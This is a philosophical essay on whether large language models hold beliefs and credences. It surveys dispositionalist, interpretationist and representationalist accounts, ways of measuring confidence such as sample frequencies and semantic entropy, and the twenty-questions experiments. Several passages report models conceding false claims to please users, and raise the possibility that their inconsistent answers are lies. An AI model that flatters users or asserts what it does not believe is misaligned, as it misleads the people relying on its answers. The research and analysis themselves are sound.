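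In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not meet these conditions in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes eggs above waffles. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. But he found that models were very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and thought this was probably enough for belief*. Models probably meet the conditions in more cases now, given that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves in the tests reported in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*.

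Schwitzgebel's account of full belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise or inner speech. On this account, a system without experience could be at most an in-between believer, however consistent its answers. *AI Wellbeing* calls accounts with this requirement wide dispositionalism and those without it narrow dispositionalism. Perfectly consistent behaviour could be enough for belief only on a narrow account.

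Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. They attribute beliefs and desires together, so a single answer can't refute a single belief. Suppose a model says the Earth is round, then says it is flat after a long argument with a user. An interpreter can conclude that the model now believes the Earth is flat, or that it still believes the Earth is round but wants to please the user. These interpretations lead to different predictions about what the model will do when it no longer has to agree with the user to please them.

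An interpreter who could invent such desires freely could attribute any belief to a model, whatever it answered, so the desires must also explain other behaviour. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models almost never conceded on well-known facts but usually endorsed the user's personal choice. A desire to please would by itself predict that they concede in both cases. A belief about the facts would explain the difference, but so would a trained habit of agreeing about preferences and resisting on facts.

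Interpretationism therefore requires enough stability for attributions of belief to predict behaviour better than the alternatives do. Davidson held that an interpreter must also find a speaker's beliefs mostly true and consistent, because otherwise nothing fixes what the speaker's words mean. For Dennett, it is enough that the attributions help predict behaviour. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter uses only behaviour, while David Lewis's may use every physical fact about the system. Someone who follows Lewis could look inside a model to decide whether a changed answer reflects a changed belief or a desire to please.

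### Inconsistency in people

If the stability premise holds for belief in general, it must hold for people. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These were the same options described differently, but only 22% preferred the certain one. If the groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other description.

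The experiment shows that people's choices can be unstable, but it is weaker evidence that their beliefs are. Almost anyone who took part would have agreed that saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die. The description changed their preferences without changing what they believed the facts were. A model whose advice changes when someone reframes gains as losses may likewise have kept the same estimate of the probabilities.

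A better human example comes from Lewis, who wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each consistent in itself, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Someone in his position might say that the street runs east to west when asked about it, but imply that it runs north to south when reasoning from the railway. Such a person seems to have conflicting beliefs about the street's direction, whereas the stability premise implies that they have none.

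Other philosophers have developed the idea of fragmented belief. Robert Stalnaker argued that a person can be in several separate belief states at once, and so can accept p in one and its negation in another without accepting the contradiction "p and not p". Andy Egan suggested that fragmentation can be useful to a mind with some unreliable ways of forming beliefs, because an error in one fragment need not spread to the rest. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo hold that a full description of what someone believes has to specify which information they can use for which purpose. For example, many English speakers can't think of a word that ends in "mt", but they immediately agree that "dreamt" is one.

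In the trivia test by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its own wrong answers when it checked them, so it could use information when checking that it had failed to use when answering. Smolin and Wilder observe that people also show all the kinds of incoherence that researchers cite against models, including framing effects, mismatches between stated beliefs and actions, and violations of the rules of probability.

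A defender of the argument can reply that models are more inconsistent than people, or inconsistent in a different way. Models vary too much for the first claim to be judged for all of them at once, and a fair comparison would require giving people the same reworded prompts and long arguments.

The claim that models' inconsistency differs in kind from people's is stronger. People's beliefs are usually fragmented by situation or task, such as walking down a street or reading a railway map. A model's answers may change when a prompt is put in the passive voice or spaced differently, and people's knowledge is not ordinarily divided in that way. This makes models' lapses harder for an interpreter to anticipate. But an unfamiliar cause is not in itself a reason to deny belief, because all three accounts define belief by its role, not by what disturbs it.

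Some of these lapses may come from the training text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) imagines an encyclopedia written in equal parts by authors who hold one set of beliefs, authors who hold another, and authors who accept both sets, contradictions included. A model trained on it would write articles that contradict one another, though many would be coherent on their own. Its contradictions would reflect disagreements between authors, whereas Lewis's three beliefs belonged to one person. The comparison fits the first stage of training best, since later training pushes a chatbot towards one manner of answering.

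People can also repair their inconsistencies permanently. Lewis noticed the conflict and revised his beliefs. A model may correct a contradiction within a conversation, but it starts the next conversation with the same parameters. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that believers ought to revise their beliefs when they meet strong contrary evidence, and that people are only obliged to do what they can do. She concludes that a state that can't respond to evidence is not a belief. Her argument seems to imply that nothing stored in a model's fixed parameters is a belief.

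Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence within a conversation. They distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular moment. A model could have occurrent beliefs, carried by its activations, even if nothing in its parameters counted as a belief. Helton's argument also implies that an answer that never changed, whatever the evidence, would be as poor a sign of belief as one that changed at random.

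### Other explanations for changed answers

The other two premises are about models, and they hold much better for some kinds of inconsistency than for others. Failures on word problems with new numbers don't count as inconsistent answers, because each new problem concerns a different proposition. Many of the supposedly irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp may also have changed the question.

In other cases, models misunderstood the task. When users wrote "I believe that X" and then asked whether they believed X, models often said whether X was true instead. The mismatched bets may have a similar cause if models had usable probabilities but applied the wrong betting rule.

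New evidence explains some of the changes models make to their answers when users object. On logic puzzles, models gave way mostly when they couldn't solve the puzzle and had some reason to defer. But in Sokol and colleagues' study, models also gave way in long conversations that contained no evidence against the Earth being round. The missing assumption about sincerity matters most in such cases, because a model might concede without believing what it says.

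Some inconsistent answers may be noise. Millière and Buckner apply a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion. Failing a task doesn't always show that the ability is missing, because something unrelated may have interfered. Random sampling can interfere in this way, but it can't explain the largest losses of accuracy after self-review.

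A defender of machine belief could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on performance. That explanation is only a guess until a test shows that removing the suspected interference also removes the failure. Nguyen and Salim ran such a test. When they told models not to check the facts, the models made far fewer errors about users' false beliefs.

These explanations don't account for all inconsistency. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, neutral rewordings usually changed whether answers were correct more often than repetition did. Another strong case is a model that repeatedly says yes to both a statement and its negation, provided it has understood both questions. These cases support the argument best, but the clearest measurements come from open models and smaller closed ones. On simple facts, the largest current models' answers vary so little that the second premise is nearly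 false.

When a model's answers to a question vary a great deal, it may be true that the model doesn't believe any of them. Similarly, a person who guesses at a hard exam question, and would guess differently tomorrow, doesn't believe the answer, but we don't infer from this that the person has no beliefs about anything.

### From some propositions to all

Judging by the figures alone, inconsistency on some questions looks like weak evidence that a model has no beliefs at all. For the median model in the study by Faghih and colleagues, rewording made no difference to correctness on 63% of MMLU questions. Instability on the rest does not by itself show that the model lacks beliefs about that 63%.

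Holism, the view that beliefs depend on one another, might explain how inconsistent answers to some questions could count against belief on others. Believing that Paris is the capital of France involves accepting that France has a capital and that Paris is a city. If a model gave inconsistent answers about all such connected claims, its consistent answer about Paris might be only a memorised phrase. But this argument applies only to inconsistency on closely related claims, so inconsistent answers about unrelated topics don't threaten a belief about Paris.

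Holism can also support the opposite conclusion. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that starts from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. Cappelen and Dever argue that answering makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that chatbots answer questions has reason to accept that they have beliefs and intentions too. A sceptic will reply that chatbots only appear to answer, and the dispute is then about what counts as really answering.

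Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to set that dispute aside with the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. This leaves open whether the system has beliefs in the full sense. Chalmers accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs in areas where they are too inconsistent, but he thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough to attribute many other quasi-beliefs. He attributes them to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, not to the model as a whole.

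Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. He points out that one could say ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, had a quasi-desire to learn more about its users. He sees a difference in kind between ELIZA and a language model, and argues that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

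The example shows that "can be interpreted" must be read strictly. ELIZA asked questions, but it did nothing else that we would expect from a desire to learn, such as using the answers later. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, could use a single inferred number to predict how the most capable models would respond to forms of decision they had held back from the inference. A test like this excludes ELIZA but does not settle whether models have beliefs in the full sense.

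Other critics accept that the steady core exists but think it misleads. When a model behaves like a believer in familiar situations, people expect it to do the same elsewhere, where it fails in ways that no believer would. These critics say that calling this "quasi-belief" is like calling rationalisation "quasi-rationality", because the resemblance is real but relying on it would be a mistake. They would rather describe which consequences of belief a model shows in each context and which it doesn't. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, similarly warned that words such as "believes" and "knows" encourage people to see the models as more human than they are.

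Whether the core is misleading depends on how well predictions based on it hold in new situations. In Smolin and Wilder's study, they held well for the most capable models but much less well for weaker ones, so the critics' warning fits the weaker models better. The critics' alternative has a precedent in Elga and Rayo, who describe human belief by listing the information available for each task. A model described this way could still have beliefs, though fragmented ones.

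### Whether models ought to be coherent

A contradiction counts as a failure of rationality only if the system ought to be consistent. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational systems, which fall short of the norms of rationality, from arational ones, to which those norms don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, and a toaster is arational. Hofweber and colleagues think that which description fits a language model depends on its training.

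Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a false belief is defective, while there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. They grant that models have internal representations, but argue that in a model trained only to predict text, these are supposed to help predict text. If a false picture of the world did this better than a true one, the false picture would be serving its purpose. They conclude that such representations are not beliefs and don't have to be coherent, especially since the training text contradicts itself, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

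If a model is trained further on people's ratings of its replies, and they rate partly for truthfulness, its internal representations gain the additional function of being true and can then be beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a system whose states have this function ought not to hold both.

A similar argument covers degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p as the probability that it assents to "Is it the case that p?", divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. To show that credences should obey the probability rules, they use a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score:

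inaccuracy = (t₁ − c₁)² + (t₂ − c₂)² + …

Each c is a credence, and each t is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that a patient has diabetes and 0.5 that the patient doesn't. If the patient has diabetes, the inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If not, it is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, would give inaccuracies of 0.32 and 0.72. These credences are more accurate whether or not the patient has diabetes, so a system that aims at accuracy has a reason to prefer them even without knowing the diagnosis. Joyce proved that for every set of credences that breaks the probability rules, there is another set that is more accurate in every possible case.

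The argument's weak point is its claim that training gives models the aim of truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they take to be true. Sharma and colleagues found that raters also tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the training might equally select for replies that people like. If so, the argument that a text predictor has no beliefs could also apply to some chatbots. Scoring solutions against an answer key during training, as Chen and colleagues did for mathematics, ties the reward more closely to truth, at least within that subject.

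If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a pure text predictor would have no beliefs even if its answers never conflicted, so inconsistency is not the reason it lacks them. Anyone who calls a chatbot irrational for contradicting itself has already assumed that it has beliefs.

The two stages of training also make contradictions hard to interpret. A model's conflicting answers may show that it has failed to be coherent, or that it has accurately learned incoherent text. To tell which, researchers would need to control the consistency of the training text. Current models train on far too much text for that, and checking even simple logical formulas for consistency can take an impractical amount of computation.

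Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms for revising beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. If they are right, it is harder to excuse a changed answer as a response to new evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to treat the text of a prompt as evidence. They cite research in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as Bayes' rule recommends.

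### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that internal representations are not enough for belief, because beliefs also have to combine with desires to produce action. They find some evidence of this in games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In one study, an early version of ChatGPT proposed more generous splits after playing as the player who responds. Programming agents offer richer evidence, since they break a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests, and change the plan when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent acts on what it takes the state of the code to be and what it is trying to achieve.

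Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless consider the evidence inconclusive. These agents get their goals from a user's instructions, they start each session without memory of earlier ones, and their behaviour may reflect a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than a unified set of goals. The first point seems the least serious, because employees also pursue goals set by others and need beliefs to do so.

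They also suggest two replies to the argument from inconsistency. One is that each session with a model creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent that plays chess in one session need not agree with one that writes poetry in another. This reply works best for long sessions, in which a belief can explain many actions. It works poorly for two rewordings of a single question, because each agent would exist for only one answer, and a belief that explains only one answer explains very little. It also doesn't address contradictions within a conversation.

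The other reply is that the instability is superficial. A model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. Inconsistent answers would then be evidence of lying, which requires having beliefs. This could explain concessions under pressure, but not why a rating changes when someone puts a sentence in the passive voice, since that change doesn't please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is across prompts, particularly in games.

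### What inconsistency can show on each account

Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly under eight of ten neutral wordings and wrongly under the other two, and gives the same answer whenever a wording is repeated. A representationalist would conclude from the two failures that the model's internal record of the fact, if it has one, doesn't always control its answer. Only evidence from inside the network could show whether the record is missing or merely blocked.

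A dispositionalist can draw a conclusion from the answers alone, because on this view the disposition to answer correctly is part of the belief. Two wrong answers out of ten make the model a slightly worse example of a believer in this fact, and more would make it an in-between case. They don't affect whether it believes unrelated facts. Schwitzgebel holds that a belief attribution need only be good enough for the use people make of it, so the number of correct answers required depends on the purpose. Eight might be enough for someone settling a bet but too few for a doctor checking a dose.

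An interpretationist would ask whether the failures follow a pattern. If both wordings are easy to misread in the same way, attributing the belief together with the misreading predicts all ten answers, and the inconsistency even supports the attribution. If the failures have no discernible pattern, attributing the belief predicts less, though it may still predict more than any alternative. An interpretationist could conclude that a model has no beliefs at all only if unpredictable failures spread through most of what it says and does.

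## Whether the frequencies of sampled answers are degrees of belief, and whose

On one proposal, a model that answers "yes" to the same question in 70 of 100 samples has a credence of 0.7 that the answer is yes. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and people have credences between 0 and 1 about anything they are unsure of. Varying answers would then reflect the model's uncertainty and would not be evidence that it lacks beliefs. The proposal fails if the frequency doesn't measure confidence. It also fails if no single system has that confidence, which is possible because each sample comes from a separate run.

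### Three measures of confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups. A researcher can ask a question many times and count the answers, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or present a statement and read off the probability of "True" as the next token. They use the example of who directed *Fight Club*. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 samples, counting answers gives it a credence of about 95% that Fincher directed the film. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its credence in Fincher is about 40%.

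When answers are one token long and sampled at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary, their frequencies converge on the token probabilities, so the first and third methods agree if they use the same prompt. Otherwise, all three methods can give different results. Suppose a researcher wants to measure a model's credence that 391 is prime (it is 17 × 23). If the model can work through the problem first, it answers "prime" in 10 of 100 samples, because most chains of thought find the factor 17. Asked for a probability, it writes "30%". If it must answer true or false with no working, "True" has a probability of 60%, perhaps because 391 looks prime.

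These values may describe confidence at different stages, just as a person might lean towards "prime" at first sight and change their mind after a few divisions. But anyone who reports one of the three numbers as the model's credence has to explain why it is the right measure. Such measures also differ in real experiments, as Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities did in the trivia test by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues.

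### What frequencies are good for

Frequencies can be useful even if they are not credences. One use is the majority voting over samples that Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability 0.6. If the draws are independent, the probability that this answer wins a vote of 11 samples is

P(win) = Σₖ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, for k from 6 to 11

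C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 11 samples. With 101 samples, the probability rises to about 98%. The formula does not depend on which answer is right, so a vote of 11 samples raises accuracy on that question from 60% to 75% if the more frequent answer is right and lowers it from 40% to 25% if that answer is wrong.

The effect of voting on a whole test therefore depends on how many questions are of each kind. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 on three-quarters of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Single answers are right 55% of the time and votes over 11 answers 63%, and the accuracy of voting approaches 75% as the number of answers grows. Voting works well on school mathematics, where the right answer is usually the most frequent. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 12 points in tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues.

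A vote of 6 to 5 and a vote of 11 to 0 produce the same winner, but the first is a warning that the answer may be arbitrary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of this kind of spread in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is zero if every sample gives the same answer, and it grows as the samples divide more evenly among more answers. If H were computed on the raw text, differences in phrasing would count as uncertainty, so the method first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The probabilities in the formula are those of the groups.

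For example, suppose a model is asked ten times who directed *Fight Club* and answers "David Fincher" four times, "It was directed by David Fincher" three times, "Fincher" twice and "Quentin Tarantino" once. With natural logarithms, the entropy over the four wordings is 1.28. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves two, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 because most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

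Low semantic entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that these consistent errors were no rarer in larger models, though other errors were. Suppose a small model makes 250 errors on a test and a large one makes 80, with 50 consistent errors each. Disagreement between samples could then reveal up to 80% of the small model's errors but only 38% of the large one's. As models improve, a unanimous answer may be right more often, while frequencies reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors.

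A number can predict a model's accuracy without being a degree of confidence that the model itself holds or uses. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. Levinstein and Herrmann are discussing probabilities that researchers extract from a model's activations, but the point also applies to frequencies that a researcher has rescaled to match how often the model is right.

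### Frequencies that depend on the settings

Sample frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature and the threshold p in top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 makes the model answer "yes" every time. Changing these settings does not change the model's parameters, so it should not change a credence stored in those parameters.

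Keeling and Street think this objection can be answered. Temperature 1 is typically the value used in training, so it is less arbitrary than other values, and sampling from the whole vocabulary adds no further distortion. Frequencies measured this way reflect probabilities that the model learned. But Keeling and Street see no positive reason yet to think these frequencies reveal credences.

The first stage of training suggests a possible reason. At each step, the model receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If 70% of the texts with a certain beginning continue with "yes" and the rest with "no", the average penalty is

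−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.7, so training pushes the output probability towards the share of texts that say "yes". That share may roughly reflect the strength of the evidence when authors disagree about an open question, but not when most of them repeat a popular mistake.

Later training can break even this link. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and "yes" is 70% likely to be right given the information it has. If it answers "yes" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is largest when q is 1. This training favours always answering "yes", so the same uncertainty that produced a frequency of 70% after the first stage could produce 100% after the second. Sampling at temperature 1 would not recover the 70%.

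### From words to propositions

Credences concern propositions, such as that Fincher directed the film, while a model's output probabilities concern tokens. Keeling and Street consider several rules for converting one into the other. Suppose a model that has just read "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" gives its next token these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 40% |
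| Sure | 10% |
| Absolutely | 6% |
| No | 14% |
| Probably | 12% |
| Unsure | 10% |
| Unrelated words | 8% |

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 40%, as the credence. This ignores other ways of saying yes, so a better rule adds up the probabilities of all forms of yes and gets 56%. But this rule counts unrelated words against the proposition, although a tendency to say "triangle" is no sign of doubt about a film. A third rule divides the 56% by the total for all forms of yes and no, 70%, and gets a credence of 80%. Hofweber and colleagues use essentially this definition.

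Keeling and Street object that the third rule discards "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. Including them is difficult because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence, and the model also assigns a probability to saying the word. There is no obvious way to combine a 40% chance of saying "yes" with a 12% chance of saying "probably" into one number.

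Rewording the question, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", may also change the probabilities, and no single wording is the correct one for measuring credence. Researchers could average over many wordings, as Faghih and colleagues did for accuracy. Keeling and Street mention a method of this kind but think it would need its own theoretical justification.

Grouping answers by meaning removes much of the effect of word choice, so this objection is weaker against sample frequencies than against the probability of a single token. But grouping is no reason to think that the remaining variation measures confidence.

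### Saying yes and no with equal assurance

Someone who is 70% sure of something does not usually assert the opposite 30% of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann propose testing measures of belief with an urn that holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, because the chance of drawing each colour is known. A person who knows the contents of the urn should have a credence of 0.6 that a randomly drawn ball is yellow, and if asked whether it is yellow, would say "probably". If they had to guess, their best strategy would be to guess yellow every time, which would be right 60% of the time. Guessing yellow 60% of the time and purple 40% would be right only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time.

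If an object has a 60% chance of being yellow and a 40% chance of being purple, a model can match those chances by answering "yes, it's yellow" in 60% of samples and "no, it's purple" in the rest, but no single answer expresses 60% confidence. If it answers "it's probably yellow" every time, the frequency of that answer is 100%, although the confidence it expresses is well below certainty.

A defender of the proposal can reply that people sometimes behave like the first model. In experiments where one of two outcomes occurs more often, many people predict each outcome about as often as it occurs, which psychologists call probability matching. In the theory of human judgement that Zhu and Griffiths applied to language models, people's reports also derive from samples. A system whose answers vary across samples may therefore still have an underlying estimate, at least if it doesn't choose its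 guesses well.

A second reply is that a credence could be a disposition that only appears over many answers, much as a coin's bias only appears over many tosses. Keeling and Street accept something similar for people. Someone with a credence of 0.95 may say 93% one time and 97% another, so no single report is reliable. But these reports stay close to 95%, and the person does not say one time in twenty that the claim is certainly false.

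This suggests combining two of the measures by asking a model for its confidence many times and seeing where the answers cluster. There is also better evidence for stated confidence, at least in strong models. Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability predicted most of what could be predicted about the best models' decisions. Their result gives no comparable support to counting yes-or-no answers.

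### Whether there is a credence to measure

A measure of credence can succeed only if the model has credences. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. One sign is that some of these researchers want models to be honest about their confidence, and worry that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the confidence a model expresses can differ from the confidence it has.

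Philosophers and economists have two conceptions of credence. For behaviourists, a credence is a number that an observer can derive from an agent's consistent choices, whatever happens inside the agent. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real state that helps to cause those choices. Keeling and Street give the research a mentalist interpretation because researchers present confidence as a way to understand a model's internal processing. Their best argument that models have credences in this sense is that such states might explain some of the models' abilities. For instance, a model that moves through a simulated environment by typing "left" and "right", and can then describe the layout, may treat some parts of the layout as more likely than others.

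They do not think the argument succeeds yet, since statistical patterns in text might explain the same ability. In 2024 they concluded that credences in language models are plausible but unproven, and that even if models have them, the numbers researchers report may generally be wrong. Smolin and Wilder's 2026 results strengthen the behaviourist case, which needs only a number that fits a model's choices, more than they strengthen the mentalist one.

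### The argument that a predictor has only statistics

Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model on its own knows nothing, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Giving it the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" amounts to asking which words are likely to come next in public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "little star" is a good continuation of "Twinkle twinkle". Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle" is not the same as knowing that "twinkle twinkle little" is true, since that phrase doesn't state anything. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" also differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

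*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly concludes that any beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. If this is right, a probability of 70% for "yes" might be a credence that "yes" comes next, but it would not be a credence about Fincher.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make a profit. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. A model that can multiply will predict what follows "17 × 23 =" better than one that relies only on how common each digit is.

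Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether a language model has beliefs as a largely empirical question, to be settled by finding out what the model uses to make its predictions. They do not claim that models must have beliefs, because in some situations a system gains little from accuracy, and in others it does better with no beliefs at all. A text predictor also has to continue fiction, propaganda and honest mistakes, where the likely continuation is often false.

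The reply is a better argument that models can have beliefs than that answer frequencies measure them. An investor's beliefs help to explain her trades, but putting 70% of her money into one company doesn't mean she is 70% sure it will succeed. Similarly, a model could use an accurate estimate of the probability that a claim is true and still produce answers in proportions quite different from that estimate, because its output also depends on what people tend to write.

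In the second part of his argument, Shanahan distinguished a bare language model from the system built around it. It makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he thought a simple chatbot had none in the full sense, because it couldn't check its words against the world. He didn't rule out that a more capable system might have beliefs.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading that models are "just" next-token predictors and so can't have beliefs. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate. He suggests that its natural setting is one where someone checks whether a pot is full of water and changes what they say as a result. The word fits better as developers give models vision, web search, the ability to run code, and control of a robot or a simulated body. Many current systems can search the web and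 run code, so his reservations about the simple chatbot of 2022 apply to them less strongly.

### The game of twenty questions

A model may also report a state of mind that it never had. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot answering the questions need not choose an object at the start, because it can generate each answer to fit the earlier ones.

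Their test is to give up, ask what the object was, and then regenerate the reply. If the first reply is "a violin" and the second is "a cello", and both fit every earlier answer, the model had not settled on one object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this with a "surprise version" of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. The other players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each answer only has to fit all the previous ones.

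Frequencies here show how far the conversation has fixed the object, which is different from their role in the original proposal. If the model names a violin in 95 of 100 regenerated replies, something in the conversation has nearly fixed the object, whereas if it names ten instruments equally often, nothing in the conversation has come close to fixing it. It would not be natural to say that the model was 95% confident in the first case, or 10% confident in the second, about which object it had chosen.

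*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, presented at a conference in 2025, turned the game into an experiment. A model received a list of ten numbers or ten objects and secretly chose one, and a second model tried to guess it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy for the list position of its choice, which kept the question out of the original game. They set the temperature to 0 for the models in the table, so random sampling should not explain any changes. The table shows how often the reported choice changed from one turn to the next, and the share of games in which another model found a contradiction among the answers.

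| Model | Numbers: choice changed | Numbers: contradiction | Objects: choice changed | Objects: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 42.9% | 11.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 81.0% | 37.7% | 41.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12.3% | 2.9% |

As Shanahan and colleagues had predicted, GPT-4o changed its reported choice at least once in every game but never contradicted itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave incompatible answers. The 100% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is strange, because a model that picked again at random from the remaining numbers would sometimes repeat its previous pick. The format of the question may have affected that result.

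The researchers describe these changes as drift away from an original goal, but the model may never have chosen an object and may instead have made a new choice at each report to fit the conversation so far. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do suggest that the reported choice did not control the answers. When the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its reported choice stable, the rate of change fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game.

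Shanahan and colleagues point out that a hidden monologue could solve the problem by letting the model write down its choice. In every case where the experiment gives a figure, models with extended reasoning still changed their reported choice at least once in 94% or more of the games. A written choice helps only if it stays in the context on later turns, and chat software often removes earlier reasoning to save space.

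The game of twenty questions provides only limited evidence about belief. A secret object exists only if the player chooses one, so a model that didn't choose one has nothing stable to report. The capital of France, by contrast, does not depend on the conversation, and a model can have learned it in training. The game shows that a model can give fluent and consistent answers without a fixed state that produces them, but its answers about Paris may still come from such a state.

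### Candidates for the believer

The believer could be the trained model, which is the same in every conversation, a single conversation, or a persona, which is a character the model plays and may play in many conversations. Facts that the model gives in every conversation, such as the capital of France, are the best candidates for beliefs of the model itself. An opinion it forms halfway through one conversation is hard to attribute to anything larger than that conversation.

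Chalmers favours the conversation, or more exactly a virtual entity tied to its memory, and rejects the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a discussion of his view, explains why with the example of an online shopping cart. A shop's software may run the cart on many machines around the world, but customers can still use it as one persistent thing. Different machines can likewise produce successive parts of one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session creates a separate agent leads to a similar view.

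Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *What does ChatGPT want?*, give a condition that can be applied to each candidate believer. As Smolin and Wilder quote it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are "predicted sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. The choice of believer then depends partly on which grouping of answers can be predicted well in this way. If answers fit together within a conversation but conflict across conversations, the conversation is the better candidate. Several candidates could also qualify, each with different beliefs.

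Shanahan and colleagues prefer to speak of characters. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs, but the system that generates it has none of its own. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup says that France are the champions, they compare its reply to that of a character speaking from the standpoint of 2018. *Where is the mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) connects the question of what counts as one mind with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. If the same internal pattern produced the same character in many conversations, the persona would be a candidate for one mind, larger than a single conversation but smaller than the model.

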